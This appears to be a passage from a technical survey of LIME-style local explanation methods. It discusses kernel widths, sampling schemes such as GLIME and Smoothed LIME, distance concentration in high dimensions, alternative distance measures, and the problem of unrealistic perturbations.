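The gradient is not always useful. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If none of the bank's trees splits between incomes of 39 and 41, a very local explanation would give income a coefficient of zero for the applicant earning 40. A zero coefficient is correct for tiny changes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the score was low. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a larger σ or a rule-based explanation for such models. They also note that their method can't handle text, because part of a word can't be deleted.

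For images, the gradient measures how f changes as a region starts to fade, whereas LIME measures the effect of hiding the region completely. The gradient still depends on the reference value, in this case black.

### How much does Smoothed LIME improve the fit?

Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on images, time series and tables, using for each method the width that gave it the highest average R². These are some of the results:

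| Black-box model | Data | LIME, R² | Smoothed LIME, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (deep network) | FordA, time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet (deep network) | Cifar10, images | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 (deep network) | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Small neural network | Compas, table | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | Compas, table | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree | Compas, table | 0.36 | 0.34 |

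The gains are large for most of the smooth models and absent for the forest and the tree. The paper states that Smoothed LIME is strictly more faithful except on step-like models, but VGG16 on MNIST is a small exception.

However, these R² values come from different neighbourhoods, and a method that can sample a tiny region of a smooth function will almost automatically get a high R².

A second test avoids this problem by checking whether the explanations include the features that a simple model uses. For logistic regression on the Compas data, Smoothed LIME found 100% of these features on average, while LIME found 52%. On the Diabetes data, Smoothed LIME found 100% and LIME found 88%. For decision trees, the methods were almost equal, at 66% and 65% on Compas and 95% and 94% on Diabetes. This is better evidence that local sampling helps with smooth models, although the clearest gains are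 for logistic regression, which is simple enough to interpret directly.

Users still have to choose σ. For three time series explained with the same ResNet, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. Adding noise to the instance can also produce unrealistic inputs, and the samples may never reach the decision boundary. Later sections cover samplers designed for each of these problems.

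### Moving the weights into the sampler

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that a program can always replace weighting with sampling. If it draws perturbations from p and weights them by π, it could instead draw them from

p̃(z′) = π(z′)·p(z′) / Z

and weight them equally, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This new sampling distribution is the effective neighbourhood itself. Without a penalty, both procedures approach the same coefficients as the number of samples grows. The difference is that the second one doesn't spend queries on samples that hardly count.

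LIME hides each region of an image with probability one half, and GLIME's version of the kernel gives an image with s hidden regions a weight of exp(−s/σ²). This weight is a product of one factor per region, so the program can keep each region visible independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). Tan and colleagues call this sampling method GLIME-Binomial.

GLIME-Gauss, another version, changes the neighbourhood itself by adding Gaussian noise to the instance. Unlike LIME, it therefore needs no reference value to fill hidden regions. Tan and colleagues tested six of these values with LIME, including black, white and the region's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the region ranked most important often changed with the value used.

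They also derive how many samples are enough to bring the coefficients within ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ. For d′ regions, ignoring constant factors, the numbers are:

- LIME, as stated in the theorem: ε⁻² · d′⁹ · 2^(8d′) · exp(8/σ²) · log(4d′/δ)
- LIME, as proved in the appendix: ε⁻² · d′⁵ · 2^(4d′) · exp(4/σ²) · log(4d′/δ)
- GLIME-Binomial: ε⁻² · d′⁵ · exp(4/σ²) · log(4d′/δ)

With 20 regions, the appendix's sample bound for LIME is about 10²⁴ times its bound for GLIME-Binomial. Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but comparing these bounds can't prove this because, like Mardaoui and Garreau's for text, they only show how many samples are sufficient. GLIME-Binomial's guarantee is also useless at a width σ of 0.25, where exp(4/σ²) is about 6 × 10²⁷.

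### GLIME's results on ImageNet

For their main experiment, Tan and colleagues took one image from each of 100 random classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They explained the ResNet18 network's prediction for each image ten times, using a different random seed each time. To measure stability, they compared the 20 top-ranked regions from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

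At a width of 0.25, LIME's index was about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 regions. Both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's R² was near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, so its surrogate was almost constant.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to vanishing weights. They calculate that an image with 10 of its 20 regions hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ at LIME's default width of 0.25. With weights this small, the ridge penalty determines the fit, as it did for the cubic at small widths. They also found that LIME was more stable at small widths when they switched the weighting off.

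### The same sample under two distances

The weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ depends on a setting that is not the package's default. The width of 0.25 is, but the package pairs it with cosine distance. In their appendix, Tan and colleagues say that they explicitly set the distance to L2 (Euclidean), following the 2016 paper. At the same width, the two distances produce very different weights:

| Distance and kernel | Weight, 1 of 20 regions hidden | Weight, 10 of 20 hidden |
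|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, exp(−D²/σ²), GLIME's formula | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Euclidean, exp(−D²/(2σ²)), the package's kernel | 0.0003 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Cosine, exp(−D²/(2σ²)), the package's default | 0.99 | 0.50 |

For the half-hidden image, the Euclidean distance is √10, or 3.16, and the cosine distance is 0.29. A width of 0.25 suits distances that never exceed 1, but with Euclidean distance, hiding even one region puts an image four widths away from the original. Xplique's documentation warns that unless the width suits the size of the input, all the similarities fall close to 0, and the results may be poor or undefined.

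The ImageNet results show that LIME fails with Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, but not that the package's default image explainer fails in this way. The default uses cosine distance, which gives typical weights near 0.5, so it should behave more like the unweighted LIME that Tan and colleagues found to be more stable.

Their other criticism, that LIME's samples are not local, does apply to the default. Without a kernel, the average sample of a 20-region image has 10 regions hidden, and weighting by the default cosine kernel reduces this only to 9.2. The explanation therefore describes how f behaves on images with nearly half their regions missing. Tan and colleagues also found that the distance between the samples and the original, measured in pixel values, was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. Setting half of an image's regions to zero would give roughly this distance,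 since √½ is about 0.71. Filling each hidden region with its average colour would bring the samples closer to the original in pixel values, but the same number of regions would lose their detail.

At a width of 0.25, GLIME-Binomial almost never alters the image. According to the paper's formula, it hides each region with a probability of about one in nine million. For an image with 20 regions, only about one run in 200 would include even one altered image among 2,048 samples. The other runs would query the model with the same unaltered image every time and provide no information about which regions matter. Their rankings could still agree perfectly if the program always breaks ties in the same way.

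This may explain why, with 128 samples, GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index is 0.95 at a width of 0.25 but only 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.49 at 5. GLIME-Gauss does not have this problem because it alters every sample, and its index stays at about 0.87 across the same widths.

Tan and colleagues also ran two tests, each with ten participants, who rated explanations from 1 to 5. When the network's prediction was correct, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. When the prediction was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. The second gap is considerable, but the study was small, and an explanation can match people's intuitions without matching the model. If LIME ran with Euclidean distance in these tests as well, participants were comparing GLIME with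 explanations that were mostly noise.

### Choosing query points by design

Random sampling leaves some of the coverage to chance, even at the right scale. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) instead choose the query points with methods from the statistical design of experiments, so that they can query f less often. This saves time and energy when each query takes a lot of computation.

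The program chooses its sample points using a D-optimal design, which minimises the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix, a measure of their combined uncertainty. With one feature, this gives two points at equal distances on either side of the instance. In an example with two features, it gives four points around the instance, each roughly two kernel widths away, where the kernel weight is about 1/8. Querying the same point again would return the same answer, so the program scatters any further samples slightly around these points. It also queries the instance itself and keeps LIME's kernel for the fit.

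The theory behind the design assumes that the outputs contain random noise and that curvature is negligible. But a black-box model usually returns the same output for the same input every time, and it can be strongly curved. For the cubic at x = 0, two points at distance u from 0 give a slope of u² − 3. This is −2 when u is 1 and zero when u is √3, so the explanation depends on the spacing of the points much as it depended on the kernel width before.

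Stadler and colleagues tested the method on the one-feature polynomial from the OptiLIME paper. They explained each of 11 points 100 times, with only 10 samples per explanation and no ridge penalty. LIME drew its samples from a neighbourhood centred on the instance. The designed samples gave a weighted squared error between 0.02% and 21% lower than LIME's at 10 of the 11 points. At the remaining point, on the edge of the data, the error was 35% higher.

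These are modest gains on a very easy problem. The search for the design used a grid of 201 candidate points. The same grid for ten features would need 201¹⁰ points, so larger problems would require another search method. The experiment also took its kernel widths from OptiLIME, which runs LIME many times to choose each width. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that this would be inappropriate for a model that takes a lot of computation to query, so the savings depend on having a way to choose the width with fewer queries.

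## What happens to Euclidean distance as dimensions multiply?

As the number of features grows, the Euclidean distances from an instance to randomly drawn perturbations become nearly equal, a tendency called distance concentration. A kernel weights each perturbation by its distance, so when the distances hardly differ, a wide kernel gives every perturbation about the same weight. A kernel narrow enough to weight them differently gives almost all of them negligible weight.

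### Why the distances become equal

Suppose a dataset has d independent features, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a random point z from the average is

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each term averages 1 and has a variance of 2. Averages add up, and so do the variances of independent terms, so D² averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). The average grows faster than the spread, and the ratio between them is √(2/d):

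| Features d | Average D² | Standard deviation of D² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 141 | 1.4% |

Taking the square root of the squared distance halves the relative spread. With 100 features, the distance D is about 10, give or take 0.7. With 10,000, it is about 100, still give or take 0.7.

Almost no points lie near the average, because a point has to be close on every feature at once. The chance that one feature falls within half a standard deviation of its average is 38%. The chance that all 100 features do is about 10⁻⁴².

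### The theorem of Beyer and colleagues

Independence and bell curves make the arithmetic easy, but concentration doesn't require them. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a far more general result about searching a database for the point closest to a query. They take a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and D_min and D_max the distances to the nearest and farthest points. If, for some constant a > 0,

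Var( Dᵃ / E[Dᵃ] ) → 0 as d → ∞

then for every ε > 0, however small,

P( D_max ≤ (1 + ε)·D_min ) → 1

If the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average as dimensions are added, the farthest point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. In the example above, with a = 2, the variance is 2/d, which approaches zero as d grows, so the condition holds.

Beyer and colleagues list other cases that meet the condition. In one, every feature is correlated with every other and each new feature varies more than the last. In another, the first few features don't dominate the distance even though the variance of the i-th feature shrinks as 1/i. The condition fails when all the features are copies of each other, because the points then lie on a line and adding more copies doesn't change their relative distances.

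The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the paper also reports simulations with a million points spread evenly over a cube. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In 10 dimensions it was about ten times as far, and in 20 only four times.

### What concentration does to LIME's weights

Take tabular LIME with binning switched off and an instance at the training average. The program draws each rescaled feature from a standard normal distribution, so D² behaves as in the table above. The default width is σ = 0.75√d, which makes 2σ² equal to 1.125d. A perturbation at the typical distance, D² = d, therefore gets a weight of

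exp(−d / (1.125d)) = exp(−0.89) = 0.41

The number of features cancels out because the default width grows at the same rate as the typical distance. This keeps the weights from vanishing, but they still become nearly equal as features are added. Their relative spread is roughly 1.26/√d, which is 13% with 100 features and 1.3% with 10,000. With 100 features, 95% of the perturbations have weights between 0.32 and 0.52.

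The effective number of samples from the previous section, divided by the number of perturbations, gives the effective share. For a large sample it approaches E[w]²/E[w²], where w is the weight. Each weight is a product of one factor per feature, and for a standard normal feature the average factor is

E[exp(−z²/(2σ²))] = 1/√(1 + 1/σ²)

Squaring the weight replaces 1/σ² with 2/σ². The effective share is therefore

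[ √(1 + 2/σ²) / (1 + 1/σ²) ]^d

| Features d | Share at σ = 0.75√d | Share at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% |
| 30 | 95% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

With 100 features and the default width, the kernel keeps nearly all the perturbations, so the surrogate is close to an ordinary regression on the whole sample. If the width is instead fixed at 0.75, even the nearest of 5,000 perturbations would typically have a weight of about 10⁻²², and LIME's ridge penalty would shrink every coefficient to practically zero.

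An intermediate kernel width doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a user narrows the kernel until the effective sample size falls to 1% of the total, or 50 out of 5,000 samples. With 2 features, the neighbourhood's standard deviation on each feature is 7% of the data's, which is clearly local. With 10 features it is 47%, and with 100 it is 84%. Fifty effective samples are also too few to determine 100 slopes.

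For an instance away from the training average, the wide kernel also shifts the neighbourhood towards that average. With 100 features, σ² is 56.25, so by the earlier formula the centre lies only 1/57.25 of the way from the training average to the instance. An instance three standard deviations above average on every feature gets a neighbourhood centred at 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.99. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and one of them is x³ − 3x, the surrogate's slope for that feature is −0.04 before any penalty, while the derivative at the instance is 24.

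Few real instances are so extreme on every feature, but the fraction 1/57.25 applies to every instance. Drawing the perturbations around the instance being explained would centre the neighbourhood correctly, but it would still be about as wide as the training data.

### The default version with four bins

With binning on, D² is the number of features whose sampled values fall outside the instance's bin. Each does so with probability ¾, so D² averages 0.75d with a standard deviation of 0.43√d. At the default width, a typical weight is exp(−0.75/1.125), or 0.51, and the relative spread of the weights is about 0.38/√d. At 100 features that spread is 3.8%, so binning makes the weights even more alike. The effective share is then 99.9% at the default width and about 6 in a billion at a fixed width of 0.75.

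How much distances concentrate depends on the number of entries in the list LIME uses to measure them, which can be much smaller than the number in the raw input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but if LIME divides it into 20 superpixels, the list has only 20 entries. Under the image version's defaults, 96% of the samples then have between 6 and 14 superpixels hidden, and their weights range from 0.81 down to 0.19, so the kernel still makes a difference. With 200 superpixels, the weights vary less, and about 95% of them lie between 0.39 and 0.62.

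In the text version, the weights don't concentrate, because removing a few words is as common as removing many, however long the text is. About a tenth of the perturbations have weights above 0.98 and another tenth below 0.02, whether the document has 50 distinct words or 5,000. The weights concentrate in the tabular and image versions because each feature is sampled separately, so the share of features that change stays close to its average when there are many of them.

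Nearly equal distances are also harmless in Smoothed LIME, which doesn't weight its samples by distance. With a noise level of 0.1 on each of 100 features, nearly all the samples are at a distance of about 1 from the instance.

### Do real data concentrate?

The main objection to applying these results is that real features are rarely independent. Income, savings and house value tend to rise together, so a table with many columns may vary in only a few independent directions. The number of such directions is called the data's intrinsic dimension.

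For bell-shaped data we can calculate how much this matters. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together account for all the variation. The squared distance from the average then has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d*), where

d* = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

With independent standardised features, d* equals d. With 100 features whose pairwise correlations are all 0.5, d* is only 3.9, so distances vary as much as they would with about four independent features.

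Beyer and colleagues placed points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far stayed about as large as in one or two dimensions. Nearest neighbours can also remain meaningful when data fall into tight clusters and the query lies inside one of them. They also tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of the queries, at least half of all the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one. The other queries had more contrast, but Beyer and colleagues still found the contrast in these data much lower than intuition from two or three dimensions would suggest.

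*Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) estimates the intrinsic dimension of 25 public datasets in several ways, four of which are in the table. One estimate counts the principal components whose variance exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest component's variance. Another measures how easily a flat surface can separate each point from the rest. The fractal estimate measures how fast the number of boxes containing data grows as the boxes shrink.

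| Dataset | Features | Principal components | Separability | Fractal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Musk 1 | 166 | 7 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Madelon | 500 | 362 | 436.3 | 13.5 |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 25 | 10.2 | 2.0 |

Most of the datasets have far fewer dimensions than columns by these measures. Madelon is an exception on two of the three measures. The estimate can depend heavily on the method, since one method gives Madelon 436 dimensions and another gives it 13.5.

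A low estimate of dimension doesn't guarantee contrast either. Beyer and colleagues point out that the corners of a cube, the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, have fractal dimension zero but are one of the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search. LIME's image version draws its lists of zeros and ones uniformly from those corners.

Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, argue that many problems have a low intrinsic dimension, and that one cannot know whether a simple explanation is possible without estimating that dimension. They present no measurements. Their argument concerns how complex a surrogate has to be, not whether a distance measure separates near points from far ones.

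The objection does not apply to LIME, because the program measures distances to its own perturbations, not to real data points. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the tabular sampler draws each feature independently, so the perturbations do not reproduce even strong correlations in the training data. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, real applicants would spread out like points in four dimensions, while LIME's perturbations would spread out like points in 100. The weights calculated above therefore hold regardless of the data's intrinsic dimension. The objection would apply to a sampler that followed the data's correlations, and its distances could keep their contrast.

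### Do other norms keep more contrast?

The Euclidean distance belongs to a family, the L_k norms:

D_k = ( Σ |xᵢ − zᵢ|ᵏ )^(1/k)

Setting k = 2 gives the Euclidean distance, and k = 1 gives the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Values of k below 1 give fractional distances, under which a route through a third point can be shorter than the direct one.

In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) compared distance norms for points with independent coordinates. They found that the gap between the farthest and nearest distances is proportional to d^(1/k − 1/2), where d is the number of dimensions and k is the order of the norm. As d increases, the gap grows for the Manhattan distance (k = 1), stays about constant for the Euclidean (k = 2), and shrinks toward zero for k = 3 or more. They recommended the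 Manhattan distance over the Euclidean, and fractional distances (k < 1) over both.

Distances with a smaller k also worked better in their experiments. On artificial data with six clusters in 20 dimensions, a standard clustering algorithm put about 99% of the points in the right cluster with k = 0.3 and 89% with the Euclidean distance (k = 2). On the Musk data, 683 of the nearest neighbours they checked had the same class as the query under the Manhattan distance (k = 1), compared with 405 under the Euclidean.

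However, a growing gap doesn't help if the distances grow faster. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, for evenly spread data, the relative contrast (the gap divided by the nearest distance) falls as 1/√d for every norm they analyse. The norm only changes a constant factor, √(1/(2k + 1)). Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance raises the relative contrast by 29%, about as much as removing 40% of the features would. For the normal distribution that LIME samples from when binning is off, the same switch raises the relative spread of distances, measured from the average, by only 7%. Even as k approaches zero, the relative spread rises by no more than 57%.

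Mirkes and colleagues tested whether the extra contrast is useful by classifying each point in 37 two-class problems, drawn from their 25 datasets, by its 11 nearest neighbours. They used eight norms, three ways of preparing the data and three measures of quality. In all nine combinations of preparation and measure, the norms with k = 0.5, 1 and 2 did not differ significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, pairwise comparisons usually favoured Manhattan over Euclidean distance by a small margin. The most extreme norms did worst, including k = 0.01, which has the most contrast, so more contrast evidently does not make a distance better at finding similar points.

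*When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) largely settles the theoretical question. For independent features that share a distribution with thin tails and not too much probability near zero, the chance that a distance differs noticeably from the typical one falls exponentially with d. The rate stays above a minimum that doesn't depend on k, so no choice of k can prevent concentration. The normal distribution meets these conditions, so the result covers LIME without binning when the instance is at the average.

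They also identify an exception, which covers LIME with binning. If each feature's difference has a positive probability of being zero, a small enough k keeps the distances from concentrating. In binned LIME, the difference is 0 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, so a perturbation that changes K features is at distance K^(1/k). At k = 0.01, changing 76 features instead of 75 makes the distance 3.8 times as large.

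This would not make the explanation more local. A perturbation with 76 changes is farther away than one with 75 under every norm in the family, so the ranking stays the same. A small k only sharpens the cut-off between perturbations that count and those that don't. With 100 features, the nearest of 5,000 perturbations still typically changes about 58 of them. Tyukin and colleagues advise caution when points outnumber features, because many points then share the same number of non-zero entries and fall into groups at nearly equal distances.

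### Manhattan distance inside LIME

Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, used the Manhattan distance in tabular LIME. They read the default kernel width as 75% of the largest possible Euclidean distance and proposed the equivalent for any L_k norm, 0.75·d^(1/k). For Manhattan this is 0.75d, because on lists of d zeros and ones the Manhattan distance is the square of the Euclidean distance, so its largest possible value is d instead of √d.

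They trained a random forest on the Breast Cancer data, which has 569 cases and 30 features, and explained its predictions for the 10% of cases held out. To measure stability, they used the coefficient index from the OptiLIME work, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Distance | Kernel width | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.75√d | 99.39 |
| Manhattan | 0.75√d | 9.48 |
| Manhattan | 0.75d | 99.35 |

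They also compared how the two distances ranked the 30 features. A feature's position differed by 8.69 places on average when the Manhattan width was left at 0.75√d, and by 0.19 when it was set to 0.75d. They reached the same conclusion about stability using artificial datasets with 10 to 40 features.

The collapse at the unadjusted width occurs because the perturbations get almost no weight. The average perturbation falls outside the instance's bin on 22.5 of the 30 features, which gives it a Manhattan weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The weights of 5,000 perturbations would add up to only about 0.08. With a ridge penalty of 1, the coefficients would then be tiny and their order mostly noise. Changing the distance in LIME without changing the width risks this result.

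Barrera-Vicent and colleagues conclude that the two distances perform similarly once the width is matched, as expected when distances concentrate. At the matched widths, typical weights are 0.51 for Euclidean distance, with a relative spread of 7%, and 0.61 for Manhattan, with a spread of 11%. The weights vary so little that both fits are close to an unweighted regression, so they should be stable and agree with each other even if neither distance measures similarity well.

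## When are two inputs close in Euclidean distance but not similar?

Two inputs can be close in Euclidean distance and still differ in ways that matter, because the distance gives a unit of every feature equal weight and ignores how features vary together. This problem is separate from distance concentration, since it occurs even with two features, when distances still vary widely. The common causes are arbitrary units, irrelevant features, correlated features and curved data.

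### Units and irrelevant features

Suppose applicant A earns $40,000 and is 30 years old. Applicant B earns $42,000 and is also 30, while applicant C earns $40,000 and is 50. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars, A is at a distance of 2 from B and 20 from C, so B is closer. If it records income in dollars instead, the distance to B becomes 2,000 while the distance to C stays at 20, so C is closer.

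The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, as LIME does when binning is off. The default binning also avoids the problem, because changing the units of income moves the bin edges too. But standardising assumes that one standard deviation of income matters as much as one of age. The textbook chapter *LIME* questions whether distances along different features are comparable at all.

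One extreme value can also distort the scale. If 1,000 applicants have an average income of 40 with a standard deviation of 15, an income gap of 30 is 2 standard deviations. Adding one applicant who earns 10,000 raises the standard deviation to 315, so the same gap is only 0.1 standard deviations. Gower distance, which divides by the range, is even more sensitive to such a value. The *LIME Pitfalls* lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning present Gower distance as a way to avoid choosing a kernel width, but warn that distant points keep some weight, which makes the explanations more global than local.

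Irrelevant features add distance without changing the model's output. Suppose the model uses only income and debt, but the table has 20 other standardised, independent columns. Two applicants with the same income and debt get the same prediction but are typically about 6.3 apart in Euclidean distance. An applicant who differs from the first only in income, by three standard deviations, is 3 away and looks much more similar by this measure.

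In LIME without binning, columns that the model ignores still count as dimensions. They waste samples if the kernel width is fixed, and they widen the kernel if the default formula sets the width. Here, the default formula would increase the neighbourhood's standard deviation for income from 0.73 to 0.96, making the explanation less local.

### Correlated features and the Mahalanobis distance

Suppose income and spending are standardised features with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a Euclidean distance of √2 from the average, (0, 0). But people who earn and spend more than average, like the first point, are common, while people who earn more but spend less, like the second, are rare.

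The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D_M(x, z) = √[ (x − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − z) ]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In this example, if two points differ by a in income and b in spending, then

D_M² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, for (1, 1) and 3.8/0.19, or 20, for (1, −1). If the data are also normally distributed, points near (1, −1) are about 13,000 times rarer than points near (1, 1).

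*Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mahalanobis distance as the Euclidean distance after whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated with equal variances. Whitening stretches the directions in which the data vary little. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the line where income and spending rise together and 0.1 at right angles to it. Dividing the squared Euclidean distance, 2, by these variances gives the same squared Mahalanobis distances as before, 1.05 and 20. Whitening also stops the choice of units from affecting the distance.

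Using Mahalanobis distance in the kernel would partly correct LIME's sampling. If LIME draws the two features independently and weights the samples with a Mahalanobis kernel of width 1 centred on the average, the features have a correlation of 0.76 in the weighted sample, compared with zero under a Euclidean kernel.

The correction has drawbacks. Whitening spreads correlated data equally in all directions, so distances concentrate as they would for independent features. It also magnifies small differences in directions where the data hardly vary, even when those differences are measurement noise or the model ignores them.

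### Curved data and shifted images

A single covariance matrix can't capture the shape of data that lie along a curve. Suppose two measurements trace a horseshoe as an illness runs from onset to recovery, covering 340 degrees of a circle with radius 10. The two ends are 3.5 apart in a straight line but 59 apart along the curve. A patient early in the illness, 30 degrees along the curve, is 5.2 in a straight line from a patient at onset, so Euclidean distance puts the recovered patient closer to the one at onset. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance matrix, hardly helps because the data spread almost equally in every direction.

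Two images can be close in Euclidean distance but look different. Consider a row of 100 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1). If 25 pixels turn grey (0.5), a quarter of the pattern disappears, but the distance from the original is only √(25 × 0.25) = 2.5. If the whole pattern shifts by one pixel instead, the row looks the same, but every pixel changes by 1 and the distance is √100 = 10, the largest possible between two such rows. A uniformly grey row lies halfway along the straight line between the original and the shifted row, 5 from each, so a blank row is closer to the original than the same pattern shifted by one pixel.

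Most photographs vary more smoothly, so a small shift changes them less. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested whether people notice such shifts by showing 30 participants pairs of photographs, 256 pixels on each side. Participants judged the pair to be the same in 93.3% of responses when there was no shift, 80.7% when the shift was one pixel, and 56% when it was two. Participants had been told to look for shifts, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer.

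Ghildyal and Liu then checked whether shifts changed which of two distorted images was closer to the original under a given distance. A one-pixel shift reversed the Euclidean ranking in 3.6% of cases, and a three-pixel shift in 10.8%. For images 64 pixels wide, the rates were 12% and 29%. LPIPS, a widely used distance that compares the features inside a neural network, was only slightly more stable, with 2.8% of rankings reversed by one-pixel shifts of the larger images. Their modified version of LPIPS reduced that rate to below 1%.

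### Distances based on human perception

Image compression researchers have tried for decades to find a distance that matches what people see. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compared pairs of distorted photographs with equal pixel error. They found that pixel error predicted which image people preferred in 51.1% of cases, and that their own distance did so in 79.9%. The first figure is close to chance partly because the pairs were matched on pixel error, but the comparison still shows how much perceived quality can vary while Euclidean distance stays the same. For one photograph, people gave the version with heavy JPEG compression an average rating of 1.66 and the version with colour noise 4.47, although the pixel errors were nearly equal.

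Saini and colleagues' distance uses a vision network that represents each patch of an image with 384 numbers. Euclidean distance between these representations had a rank correlation of 0.784 with human ratings. Keeping only the 64 directions that most affect the network's output raised the correlation to 0.850, so irrelevant features were part of the problem. They fitted these directions without human ratings, but used ratings to choose among 245 configurations.

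Ohayon and colleagues instead derive a distance from the data. They add noise to two images at many levels and compare the errors a denoising network makes on each. For Gaussian data, this distance is exactly the Mahalanobis distance. For other data, it adapts to the local shape of the distribution. When the data form a thin surface, it is most sensitive to changes that move an image off that surface.

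They trained the network on photographs without human ratings, and the distance matched people's judgements of distorted photographs about as well as distances trained on such ratings. It did worse on textures, where people consider two different pictures of the same brick wall more alike than a sharp and a blurred copy of one picture. A variant that did well on textures did poorly on the distorted photographs. Ohayon and colleagues had to train part of the distance on human ratings to get good results on both. Similarity evidently depends on the comparison people are making.

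A model may also respond differently to two inputs that look alike to a person. Ghildyal and Liu cite a finding by Azulay and Weiss that moving an image by one pixel changed a classifier's top answer for 30% of 1,000 images. The two versions would be near neighbours under a perceptual distance, but a simple surrogate might fit the classifier badly across them. Such a distance is still useful for explaining how a model behaves on inputs that people consider alike.

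### Unrealistic inputs from independent perturbation

The distance only ranks the inputs that the program draws, and many of these may be unlike anything in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes data whose n features arise from a smaller number d of hidden causes. Apart from noise, such data must satisfy n − d constraints, which confine them to a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold. Changing only one feature usually breaks a constraint, for example by pairing an age of 19 with 25 years of employment.

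This happens often even with two features. If income and spending have a correlation of 0.9 and the program draws them independently, about 35% of its samples fall in the region that contains only the most unusual 1% of real people. With ten such pairs, about 99% of samples have at least one pair in that region, compared with 10% of real people.

Training does little to constrain the model's outputs on these inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these outputs as extrapolation. A linear model extends its usual trend, a random forest repeats the value of whichever leaf the input falls into, and a neural network could return almost anything. Since the surrogate is fitted to these outputs, the explanation may describe behaviour that never affects a real prediction. The *LIME* chapter warns that data scientists can manipulate explanations to hide a model's biases, and unrealistic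 queries make this easier.

Frye and colleagues show how unrealistic inputs can mislead an explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of that point's hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value, which made those points outliers. They trained a forest to detect the outliers, and it classified every point correctly.

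They then explained its outputs with Shapley values, which measure how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order of revealing the features. While a feature is unknown, the program fills it in from other data. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. When the program filled in unknown features without regard to the known ones, a quarter of explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Filling them in realistically produced far fewer wrong explanations.

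The unrealistic inputs were outliers, so the forest flagged them even when the five unusual features were absent. Outlier detection is therefore an especially hard case for independent perturbation. Frye and colleagues had also created the true distribution, so they could sample from it, which is rarely possible with real data.

### True to the model or true to the data?

These results suggest that explainers should use only realistic inputs, but researchers disagree about this. Most of the debate concerns Shapley values, where the choice is between marginal and conditional sampling. Marginal sampling fills in the unknown features from the data regardless of the known ones, while conditional sampling uses only values consistent with the known features. LIME ignores more of the dependence between features than marginal sampling does, because it also draws the changed features independently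 of one another.

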